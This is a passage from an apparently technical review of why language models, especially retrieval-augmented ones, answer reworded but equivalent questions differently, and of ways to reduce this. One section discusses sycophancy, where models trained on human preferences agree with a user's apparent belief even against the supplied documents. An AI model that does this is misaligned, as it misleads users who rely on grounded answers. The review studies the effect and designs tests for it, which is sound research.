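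Yun and colleagues expected framing to matter more when patients used everyday language. They simplified the medical terms for 363 reviews, changing "uterine carcinosarcoma" to "womb cancer", for example, and repeated the effectiveness and efficacy questions. The gap was 3.6 points in plain language and 4.6 in technical language, and they found no significant interaction between framing and style. Even if we treat every pair as independent, the margin of error on the one-point difference is more than two points, so the test rules out only a fairly large interaction. It also can't show whether plain terms would retrieve different documents.

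### Questions that take a claim for granted

A question can also contain a presupposition, a claim that its wording takes for granted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used three versions of health questions with known answers. For "Can dupixent treat eczema?", where the correct answer is yes, the version consistent with the truth attributed the claim to the user's doctor and asked for more information on how the drug works. The inconsistent version was "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" For treatments that don't work, the researchers swapped the two templates.

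In the main experiment, each model received a single document, and all three versions came with the same one. Helpful documents agreed with the medical consensus and harmful ones contradicted it. The score was the share of answers that agreed with the consensus, according to an LLM judge. With helpful documents on 27 general health questions, the scores were:

| Model | Consistent (%) | Neutral (%) | Inconsistent (%) |
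|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.2 | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| Phi-4 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.2 | 93.9 | 89.1 |

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that, across models and datasets, accuracy is highest when the question agrees with the truth, lower when it is neutral, and lowest when it contradicts the truth. With helpful documents, only three of the six models in the paper's table follow that order, and none do on a second set of 22 questions about COVID-19. On that set, GPT-5 was right more often when the question contradicted the truth (95.8%) than when it agreed with it (86.0%).

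The pattern is clearer when the document is missing or wrong. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

| Questions | Document | Consistent (%) | Neutral (%) | Inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health | None | 81 | 75 | 60 |
| General health | Helpful | 97 | 96 | 92 |
| General health | Harmful | 44 | 37 | 30 |
| COVID-19 | None | 92 | 89 | 87 |
| COVID-19 | Helpful | 91 | 93 | 94 |
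| COVID-19 | Harmful | 74 | 67 | 66 |

On general health questions, the difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent wording was about 20 points with no document and between four and five points with a helpful one. The helpful document therefore removed most of the effect, though scores close to 100% also leave less room for a difference.

A low score in the harmful-document rows is not a failure of grounding, because a model that repeats a misleading document is faithful to it but wrong. These rows do suggest that a user's correct belief can draw the model away from a bad document. A language model wrote the most misleading documents from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. But with those, GPT-4.1 answered at most 4.4% of general health questions correctly under any wording, so framing made little difference to its accuracy.

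These comparisons use few questions. The 229 helpful documents for the general health set cover only 27 questions, and the published margins of error appear to treat every answer as independent. DeepSeek's 14-point fall is hard to dismiss, but differences of a point or two mean little, especially without repeated runs of the same wording. The templates also differ in more than their presuppositions. One cites a doctor and asks for an explanation, and the other expresses disbelief, so the study can't show which of these features changed the answers.

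### Fixed texts in law and finance

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested leading questions in law, finance and medicine while keeping the text the same. The texts were people's descriptions of legal problems, short scenarios about courtroom evidence, posts from a personal finance forum and clinical case reports. Nine open models classified each text using greedy decoding, without written reasoning.

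In the multiple-choice version, the models scored between 55% and 62% on neutral questions. The researchers then asked questions that named one of the four options, such as "Is this a consumer question?" Half of these questions named the right option and half named a wrong one, so a model that always agreed would get only the first half right. The table shows the smallest and largest models from three families, with scores combined across the fields.

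| Model | Question names the right option (%) | Question names a wrong option (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 33.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 19.2 |

The larger models gained less from a correct suggestion and lost less from a wrong one. The framing effect is much bigger here than in the Cochrane test, but the tasks are very different. Many of the texts could fit more than one label, which gives a suggestion more influence. In one, someone wants to bring a small-claims case against a chain store. The answer key lists "courts" as correct and "consumer" as wrong, although the dataset's definition of a consumer issue includes small claims about the quality of a service.

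Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of even one text correctly. This is not as bad as it sounds, because each text had about 63 versions, and even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would fail nearly half of the texts. The answer key is also doubtful for some versions. If a text does concern the courts, the key's answer to "is this not a courts question?" is "no", but in ordinary English the natural answer is "yes, it is". The models' average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, from 52% to 61%, is a better measure of how hard the questions were, since guessing would score about 50%.

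In a larger finance study, *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed the role assigned to the model. Twelve models scored the evidence in 3,575 company filings from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The instructions asked for a neutral reading but also gave the model a role, such as short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls). In the main analysis, which covered the four roles with the strongest effects, the role moved the score by 0.20 on average when it also influenced which passages the system retrieved. When every role received the same passages, about 69% of that effect remained, ranging from 44% to 89% across models.

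Asaad and colleagues measured the average shift in the score over thousands of filings, so random variation between runs largely cancels out and the direction of the effect stays visible. Their result means that a role in the prompt template can bias how a model reads fixed documents, though it is not direct evidence about the effect of how a user words a question.

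## Why wording changes the answer

A fixed-evidence test can show that a rewording changed the answer, but not why. Sometimes the question was underspecified and both answers are reasonable, but clear questions with sufficient documents can also get different answers. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which traces how phrasing shifts the position a model takes, says that earlier findings about paraphrases "remain largely behavioral", meaning that researchers mostly compared outputs without looking inside the model.

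Some proposed explanations describe how a small change in any input can spread through a network until it changes a token in the answer. Others explain why a particular wording would push the answer in a particular direction, for instance by drawing the model's attention to a different passage. Several could be true at once. The evidence is uneven, because many experiments gave the model no documents and some changed the template rather than the question.

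### Distance between equivalent prompts

Each layer of a model computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) argue that answers change because two prompts with the same meaning don't end up in nearly the same state.

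Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of the two prompts at one layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability the model then gives to token $y$. If the states are close together, the rest of the network behaves almost linearly between them, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_h \log \pi$, lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the state changes. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. The size of the change is therefore at most about

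$$\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

If the gradient or the distance is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models of up to four billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but its product with the distance still grew. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them, so nothing forces the difference in probability towards zero.

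The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a large upper bound doesn't imply a large change. The change also depends on the angle between the gradient and the displacement. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so if the two were unrelated, the linear estimate would be only about 2% of the bound. The expansion also assumes a small distance. At a distance of 70, the omitted terms may matter more than the linear one, and the real change could exceed the bound.

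Comparing the bound across layers is also a problem. The change in the final probability is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so if the bound held at every layer, the smallest value would apply and growth in later layers would be irrelevant. The bound probably fails in the early layers, because the formula uses one vector, apparently the last token's state, while later layers also draw on the states of earlier tokens. Two prompts that end in the same word can have nearly identical states at that word in the early layers and still get different answers.

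The figure of 70 is hard to interpret on its own. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring, which caps any distance at 2, so they can't have scaled the language model's vectors this way. Hidden states often get longer in later layers, and the distance between two of them can then grow even if the angle stays the same. It would help to compare the figure with the distance between prompts with different meanings. Within each model family, the average bound rose with a standard measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family had only two or three models.

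Their intervention is more direct evidence. They took the hidden state of one prompt at a chosen layer, overwrote it with the state of an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. Without the intervention, the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed between prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, a factor of about two, at three-quarters. Sensitivity to wording fell in all 11 models on all four datasets.

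Setting the distance to zero in this way also copies everything else about the second prompt's state, so the experiment can't show that distance is the important property. It confirms only that the hidden state carries the effect of the wording, which it almost has to. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), final-layer states that looked similar still contained different information, and swapping them between two contexts changed the predictions accordingly. A short distance therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer. Liu and Chu's bound allows for this, since a steep gradient can turn a small displacement into a large change.

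Most of these measurements are also about templates. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so a letter is a more natural continuation in some than in others. In most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens when only the question changes.

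In a separate comparison on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors shifted the hidden states the most and paraphrases the least. But Perçin and colleagues found that models mostly recovered from light typing errors when they had the correct documents, so a large shift in the hidden states doesn't necessarily do much harm.

Perçin and colleagues also examined hidden states with documents present, giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct original and reworded BioASQ questions with identical correct documents. They used principal component analysis to plot the final-layer states at the last token along the two directions in which the states varied most. Even with correct documents, the states for the reworded questions scattered away from those for the original questions, most clearly for redundant and ambiguous wording.

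Redundancy and ambiguity also lowered accuracy on BioASQ, as we would expect from the distance argument. But these kinds of rewording are the most likely to change a question's meaning, and a model should represent questions differently when their meanings differ. The plot also leaves out most of the dimensions and doesn't show how much scatter goes with a changed answer.

### Unstable combinations of words

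Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for the source of the change in combinations of input words. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, although neither word means that alone. To measure such an effect, they hide some of the words and record the model's log odds of giving the correct answer, $v$. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

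$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

In an invented example, the log odds are 3.0 with both words visible, 0.5 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3, so most of the effect comes from the two words appearing together. The same pattern of additions and subtractions extends to larger combinations.

The researchers then made small formatting changes to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and compared each important interaction before and after. If its value changes from $I$ to $\hat{I}$, its instability is

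$$\frac{|I - \hat{I}|}{(|I| + |\hat{I}|)/2}$$

The score is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2, the maximum, whenever it reverses sign. Averages for 50 open models ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is high, because an interaction that kept its sign would have to grow to about four and a half times its original size to score 1.268.

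Four factors were associated with lower instability. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were almost always steadier than their base versions, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. This was true even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token. Mixture-of-experts models may be less steady because a new template can send the input through different parts. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced instability, and for most models the first example made the largest difference. All four factors mainly reduced instability in combinations of a few words and had little effect on combinations of many words.

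When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. But most were also unstable when the answer did not change. Qin and colleagues see this as hidden instability that a comparison of answers would miss. But if interactions can change this much without affecting the answer, their instability alone can't explain why the answer changes in other cases. Across models, the measured instability does fall as output consistency rises, so it is related to how much the answers visibly change.

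The interactions always add up exactly to the model's output, whatever the model does internally, so this match doesn't prove that the model uses these combinations. Larger combinations are also bound to look noisier, because an interaction among $k$ words combines $2^k$ outputs. If each output moves independently by a typical amount $s$, the interaction moves by about $2^{k/2}s$, which is $2s$ for two words and $32s$ for ten. The researchers used a version of the method that favours a few strong interactions. This may reduce the problem, but the arithmetic may still cause some of the instability of large combinations.

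The main tests used multiple-choice questions without retrieved documents. A further test on Dolly-15k, a set of open-ended tasks, used paraphrases and reordered instructions, and the same four factors reduced instability. With documents, the most interesting combinations would pair a word in the question with a sentence in the evidence. For example, this method could detect it if "loan period" gave the exam-week sentence in the projector notice more weight than "keep" did.

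### Near-ties between tokens

The model gives each candidate token a raw score, or logit. Under greedy decoding, as Du and Khan show, the chosen token changes only if some competitor gains more on the leader than the original gap between their scores. With two candidates and a gap of $g$, the leader's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose an answer about the projector begins "You can keep it for" and the model has to choose between "seven" and "two". A rewording shifts the gap by 0.3 in favour of "two". The result depends on how close the candidates were to begin with:

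| | Gap before | Probability of "seven" before | Gap after | Probability of "seven" after | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.08 | 52% | −0.22 | 45% | "two" |
| Clear preference | 2.94 | 95% | 2.64 | 93% | "seven" |

The same disturbance reverses the near-tie but barely affects the clear preference. This would explain how harmless rewordings can change some answers and leave most alone. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to save memory, derives the expected share of changed tokens for small random disturbances:

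$$\text{share changed} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps near zero, which measures how common near-ties are, and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the shift in the gap. The formula should also apply to rewording if the shifts are small and unrelated to the gaps.

Several studies support the prediction that rewording changes an answer most often when the top two answers are nearly tied. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French questions and sorted those that six models had answered correctly into four groups, based on the gap in probability between the top two answers. For every model, the group with the smallest gaps had the most changes from right to wrong. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), models trained to choose from fixed options changed their decisions after a rewrite about as often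 as the gaps alone predicted, and this held in each tenth of the data.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) comes closer to a fixed-evidence test, because the model answered reworded questions about the same medical image. The paper measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. In a random pair of one item whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the first had higher entropy about 82% of the time. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only rewrites that preserved the clinical meaning, so bad paraphrases don't explain it.

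Near-ties can also explain why accuracy often stays level while individual answers change. When the right and wrong answers are almost tied, a small shift may correct some answers and spoil others, leaving the total about the same. *SecJev* (2026), which tests models that make cybersecurity decisions, paraphrased 1,400 questions while keeping the evidence fixed. Depending on the model's size, 95.36% to 98.36% of answers stayed the same. The nine-billion-parameter model gave one fewer correct answer overall, although its accuracy fell from 95% to 89% on one task and rose from 88% to 95% on another. These models choose from set options, so free-text answers may not be as stable.

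Evidence suggests that near-ties don't fully explain why rewording changes a general language model's answers. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Llama-3.3-70B's average confidence was between 0.85 and 1.00 even in the groups of decisions that rewrites changed. Either its stated probabilities were a poor measure of the true gaps between options, or the rewrites changed those gaps a lot. A tester therefore can't assume that a confident answer will stay the same when the wording changes.

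*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves that greedy decoding keeps choosing the same tokens as long as the gap between the top two scores at each step is more than twice the largest change in any score. The guarantee ends at the first different token, because the model then continues from different text. For example, an answer that begins "You can keep it for two" would naturally go on to discuss exam weeks and may never mention the general limit.

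Rounding differences slightly change a model's scores while the prompt stays identical, so they can be used to measure how often outputs diverge as they get longer. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a faster method that checks four tokens at once and so rounds slightly differently. Of 150 outputs, 32.0% had diverged by token 64 and 60.0% by token 128. If the chance of divergence were constant at each token, about 54% would have diverged by token 128, so the measured growth is close to what we would expect if outputs repeatedly encountered near-ties between token scores.

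In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), a study of a similar method, the median gap between the top two logits was 0 where outputs diverged and 3.0 over all positions. The gap was at most 0.023 at all 47 points of divergence, but only 1.1% of all positions had a gap that small. This implies that the density of gaps near zero is roughly 0.5 per logit. If a rewording shifted the gaps in that model by 0.1 on average, the formula above would predict a change at about 2.4% of positions, and about half of 30-token answers would differ somewhere.

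Many of those differences would be harmless. Two-thirds of the diverging texts in that study later shared a run of eight tokens with the original, while the rest did not. Answering "Up to seven" instead of "Seven" need not change the meaning, but answering "two" does. Near-ties explain which answers are vulnerable, but not why a particular wording favours one of the candidates.

### Memory against the documents

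Training may be one reason wording changes the answer. Wording that closely resembles the model's training text might make it rely more on what it learned in training, while other wording might make it rely more on the document.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, developed a way to measure how much a supplied text changes a model's answer. For a question $q$ and a text $c$, the persuasion score is

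$$\psi = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $a$. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 without the text and 0.2 with it, the score is about 1.36. If the text doesn't change the probabilities, the score is 0.

The researchers applied this to six Pythia models, released in 2023, with up to 12 billion parameters. For each of 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, they wrote two yes-or-no questions and two open prompts. Each supplied text was a single sentence that could contradict what the model had learned, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz."

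Rewording a yes-or-no question made very little difference to the persuasion score. On average, the false sentence moved the model about as much before one wording ("Is Slovenia's capital Ljubljana?") as before another with the same meaning ("Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?"). This counts against the idea that any small rewording changes how much the model relies on its memory rather than the documents. But the model's probabilities on yes-or-no questions were also concentrated on fewer answers, which leaves less room for the score to vary.

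The score varied more between the two open prompts, the question "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Slovenia is". Du and colleagues point out that the unfinished sentence has more plausible continuations, so the two are not strict paraphrases.

The difference between yes-or-no and open questions was clearer. Adding "Definitely" to the supplied sentence generally made it more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones. The researchers suggest that the models may simply have associated "definitely" with "Yes" and "not" with "No". A "not" in the question might similarly influence the answer to "Does it not work?", even if the model reads the trials the same way. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it put these words in the supplied sentence rather than the question.

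Memory also had more influence when the subject was familiar. For 73 of the 122 kinds of fact, the supplied sentences changed the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers to open questions significantly less when the questions were about real people and places than when they were about invented ones. With yes-or-no questions, the same was true for 61 kinds. If memory causes wording effects in a grounded system, those effects should therefore be strongest when the subject is well known and the document contradicts what the model learned.

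Perçin and colleagues tested a system that paired Llama with the BGE-Base retriever. They correlated the change in the closed-book score after a rewording with the change in the score with retrieved documents. The highest correlation was 0.23, for ambiguous wording on BioASQ, and none was above 0.16 on Natural Questions. If the system often answered from memory, rewordings that lowered the closed-book score should have lowered the score with documents more consistently. But low correlations are also likely when few answers change, so this is only weak, indirect evidence against the memory explanation.

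*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) introduces a measure of how far a text moves the model towards a chosen target answer. Unlike a persuasion score, this measure shows which way the answer moved. In a fixed-evidence test, the target could be the answer the document supports. A lower value under one wording would mean that the document moved the model less towards that answer, even if the final answer hadn't changed.

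### Attention to different passages

Wording can also change how much weight a model gives to different parts of the documents. The projector notice states a general limit in one sentence and an exam-week limit in another, and a model that gives more weight to one may leave out the other. Suppose the attention scores for the two sentences are 2.0 and 1.0 under one wording. The exponential formula converts these scores to weights of 73% for the general limit and 27% for the exam-week limit. If another wording raises only the second score to 2.0, each sentence gets 50%.

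A model calculates many sets of attention weights in parallel, one for each attention head. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, searched for the heads that connect a question with the relevant passage. They scored each head $h$ by the attention that the question's tokens pay to the tokens of a document $d$:

$$\text{score}_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} A^{(h)}_{i,j}$$

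Here $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the question. The query-focused set consists of the heads with the highest scores for passages known to be relevant. *DySCO* (2026) reports that this set is typically 1–2% of all heads.

To check that these heads mattered, the researchers disabled 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of its heads. The model then failed almost completely to find a piece of information hidden in a long irrelevant text. Disabling 32 heads chosen by an older method, which selects heads that copy text word for word, reduced performance much less. The researchers also used the query-focused heads' attention to rank passages from long chat histories. This ranking found 85.6% of the relevant material, compared with 73.2% using all heads and 59.8% using randomly chosen heads.

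Any two of the three separate question samples also shared at least 50 of their top 64 attention heads. Two paraphrases of a question therefore probably use the same heads, and any difference would be in where those heads attend. The study shows that wording could redirect attention through these heads, but it didn't compare paraphrases, so it doesn't show that ordinary rewording does.

Copying heads may not be the only part of the model involved. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified heads that influence a model's attention as a whole. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top 20 of these heads were also among the top 20 copying heads, so measuring only one group could miss a shift in attention elsewhere.

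Some behaviour looks like misdirected attention. For instance, the reading model that got the *Doctor Who* date wrong chose a year next to a word that the new question introduced. But attention to different passages is a less likely explanation for the Cochrane results, because opposite framings barely changed which trials the models cited. Citations are only a rough guide to attention, though, and a model can focus on a different sentence of the same abstract.

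### Agreement learned in training

Training may also help explain why leading questions change the answer. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it again on people's judgments of which answers are better. If those people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement, and the model may agree with what the user seems to believe even when the documents contradict it. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

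This explanation predicts that the answer will move towards the one the wording suggests. It can't explain why neutral paraphrases, such as the two projector questions, get different answers, because they don't suggest an answer.

Agreement-seeking could explain how framing shifted answers in the Cochrane conversations and FramingQA, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's answers to the COVID-19 questions with helpful documents, which shifted in the opposite direction.

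A model could also shift towards the suggested answer for simpler reasons. "Is this a consumer question?" puts the word "consumer" in the prompt, which may make that label more probable even if the model has no tendency to please the user. The presupposition in "How ineffective is the treatment?" could have a similar effect.

None of those framing tests compared the same model before and after training on human preferences, so they can't show that this training caused the effect. Qin and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned on instructions and found the fine-tuned ones less sensitive to changes in formatting. But such changes don't express an opinion, so the same training could make a model steadier under neutral rewording and also more inclined to agree with a leading question.

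### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To run these experiments, a tester needs a set of paraphrases, saved documents, and a model whose probabilities and hidden states they can read. They also need the pairs of wordings that produce different answers more often than repeated runs of the same wording do.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that only 0.16% of the pairs of equivalent questions in a standard test set got opposite answers. The researchers therefore built a separate collection of equivalent questions about the same image on which the model reliably contradicted itself.

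A tester can check for near-ties by finding the first token at which two answers differ in substance and recording the gap between the candidate tokens under each wording. Small gaps would support the near-tie explanation. The tester can then keep the first wording, force the model to write the other answer's token at that point, and let it continue. If the model reaches the other conclusion, that one token was enough to decide the answer. If it returns to its original conclusion, the wording must also have affected later steps.

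To check the role of memory, the tester can prepare three versions of the documents. One agrees with the model's closed-book answer, one contradicts it, and one describes an invented subject the model can't have learned about. For example, the contradicting document could say that the Cannes film festival takes place in October, and the invented one could describe a festival that doesn't exist. If memory is responsible, wording should matter most when the document contradicts what the model learned, and the changed answers should move towards the closed-book answer.

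Testing for competition between passages requires changing the documents as well as the wording. The tester can replace everything except the supporting sentences with unrelated text of the same length. If the wording effect disappears, the original passages were probably competing. A more precise test would leave the documents intact and stop only the query-focused heads from attending to the competing sentence. If this restores the correct answer and blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads does not, that is good evidence that attention to the competing sentence caused the error.

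Testing for agreement-seeking requires attributing the same suggestion to different sources. The user might write "I think this treatment works" in one version and "A leaflet claims that this treatment works" in another, with the same neutral question after each. If the model tends to agree with the user, the user's own belief should influence the answer more than the leaflet's claim. If the words themselves make an answer more likely, the two versions should have similar effects. Running both versions on the model before and after preference training would show whether that training causes the agreement-seeking.

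Testing the distance explanation requires a better control than overwriting one state with another. The tester could move the first wording's hidden state towards the second's in small steps, then move it by equal amounts in random directions. If only the steps towards the second state change the answer, direction matters and distance alone is a poor explanation. Another useful control, used in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), is to replace the states both in the layers that a prompt changed most and in those it changed least, because a large internal change doesn't prove that a layer affects the output.

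The tester should also apply each intervention to pairs whose answers already agreed, because blocking an attention head or replacing a hidden state can disrupt a model in general. If an intervention corrects some unstable answers but changes many stable ones, it hasn't isolated the effect of wording.

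## Reducing the dependence on wording

An operator whose system gives different answers to equivalent questions can most easily change the question before it reaches the model, the number of answers the system generates, or the prompt template. Training the model costs more and requires access to its weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training. An operator without that access can still switch to another model.

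### Rewriting questions into a standard form

A system can rewrite every question before the generator receives it. If "How long can I keep a projector?" and "What is the loan period for projectors?" both become "What is the maximum loan period for a projector?", the retriever returns the same documents for both and the generator gets the same prompt. The rewriting adds one model call per question.

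Some existing tools only partly reduce this dependence. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a step that rewrites a follow-up message as a complete question. The step rewrites only when necessary, so two differently worded questions that are already clear would probably keep their different wording.

The rewriter is usually a language model too, so it may turn two paraphrases into two different standard questions. Let $c$ be the share of pairs that become identical. If the other pairs agree as often as before, consistency after rewriting is

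$$A_{\text{after}} = c\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{before}}$$

If consistency starts at 68%, a rewriter that makes half the pairs of questions identical would raise it to 84%, assuming the model always gives the same answer to identical questions. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the rewriter is most likely to merge questions that were already similar, and those may have received the same answer anyway.

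Rewriting can also change what the user asked. A rewriter that adds "outside exam weeks" to every projector question would make the answers consistent but mislead anyone who borrows a projector during exams. The prompt in *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) requires the rewriter to state whether it added information, list each assumption, and rate how plausible it is that the user shares it. An operator could use such a list to decide when to ask the user instead of assuming.

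*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) describes a stricter check for rewritten benchmark questions, in which the rewriter also has to answer its new question. A second model then compares the new question and answer with the originals, and the researchers discard rewrites that differ too much. The second model also scores how much each question gives away its answer. A live system could compare the questions but not the answers, because it has no correct answer to compare with.

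### Answering several wordings and voting

Instead of choosing one standard question, a system can paraphrase the user's question several times, answer each version, and return the most common answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a share $p$ of wordings lead to the more common one. With five wordings, the vote returns that answer with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

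Two users then get the same answer with probability $P^2 + (1-P)^2$:

| Wordings that lead to the more common answer | Two users agree, single answers | Two users agree, votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% |

Voting works well if only a few wordings lead to a wrong answer, but it doesn't help when the wordings split evenly. If the more common answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy. When 70% of wordings lead to the wrong answer, a single answer is right 30% of the time and a vote among five only 16% of the time. Real gains should also be smaller than those in the table, which treats the five wordings as independent, because paraphrases of one user's question tend to resemble it.

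*CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) replaces the vote with a test of confidence. The system answers the original question and its paraphrases, then asks a model whether each candidate answer is valid under each wording. It converts the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability and ranks the candidates by their average probability minus a penalty for variance. For example, a candidate with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 beats one with 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, although both average 0.8. The idea is that a correct answer keeps its support when the wording changes, while an answer based on misleading text loses support under some wordings.

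Sun and colleagues' method beat the best earlier multi-query system in exact-match accuracy by 4.76 points on TriviaQA and 9.12 on MuSiQue. With four paraphrases, it has to generate five full answers and run up to 25 short validity checks, in addition to rewriting the question and reranking the documents. It starts from one pool of documents but reranks it for each wording, so the generator doesn't receive identical evidence each time. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often two users who word a question differently would get the same answer.

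Voting over repeated answers to one wording is less useful for reducing this dependence. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) gives every voter the same question and documents, so the vote can smooth out random variation between runs but not the effect of the user's wording. Under greedy decoding, the voters would nearly always give the same answer.

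Xie and Sun tested Llama-3.1-8B with three voters on 500 questions per dataset. The system's exact match score was 37.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 38.2% for ordinary RAG, and 61.1% on TriviaQA, compared with 60.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score nearly doubled, from 14.8% to 28.6%. Most of that gain probably came from running several searches and pooling the results, since those questions need facts from more than one document. With five voters, the system makes ten model calls per question.

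Operators also have to decide how to count refusals. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a system that votes over repeated runs, has a setting that drops blank answers if any run gave an answer. This helps when the documents contain the answer and some runs missed it. When the documents don't contain it, a single guess overrides four correct refusals. If each of five runs has a 20% chance of guessing, at least one will guess 67% of the time, so a system whose runs usually refuse would usually return a guess. With long answers, the system also has to group those that agree before it can count votes, and this grouping introduces further errors.

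### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Changing the prompt template takes even less work. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* tests two changes, adding worked examples and telling the model to reason step by step before it answers. The table shows judged generator consistency in per cent.

| Dataset | Llama, plain | Llama, examples | Llama, step by step | Qwen, plain | Qwen, step by step |
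|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| HotpotQA | 71.9 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| ELI5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| Natural Questions | 68.2 | 68.2 | 70.5 | – | – |

Worked examples made almost no difference to Llama. The table leaves out Qwen with examples because those results look doubtful. On all five datasets, Qwen's accuracy and BLEU scores are the same to one decimal place with and without examples, which would be very unlikely if the examples had changed the answers. Its judged consistency still differs by up to 2.8 points, so the judge may have given different verdicts on the same text. Llama's word-overlap scores on Natural Questions also match. That leaves five real comparisons, with changes between −1.7 and +1.2 points.

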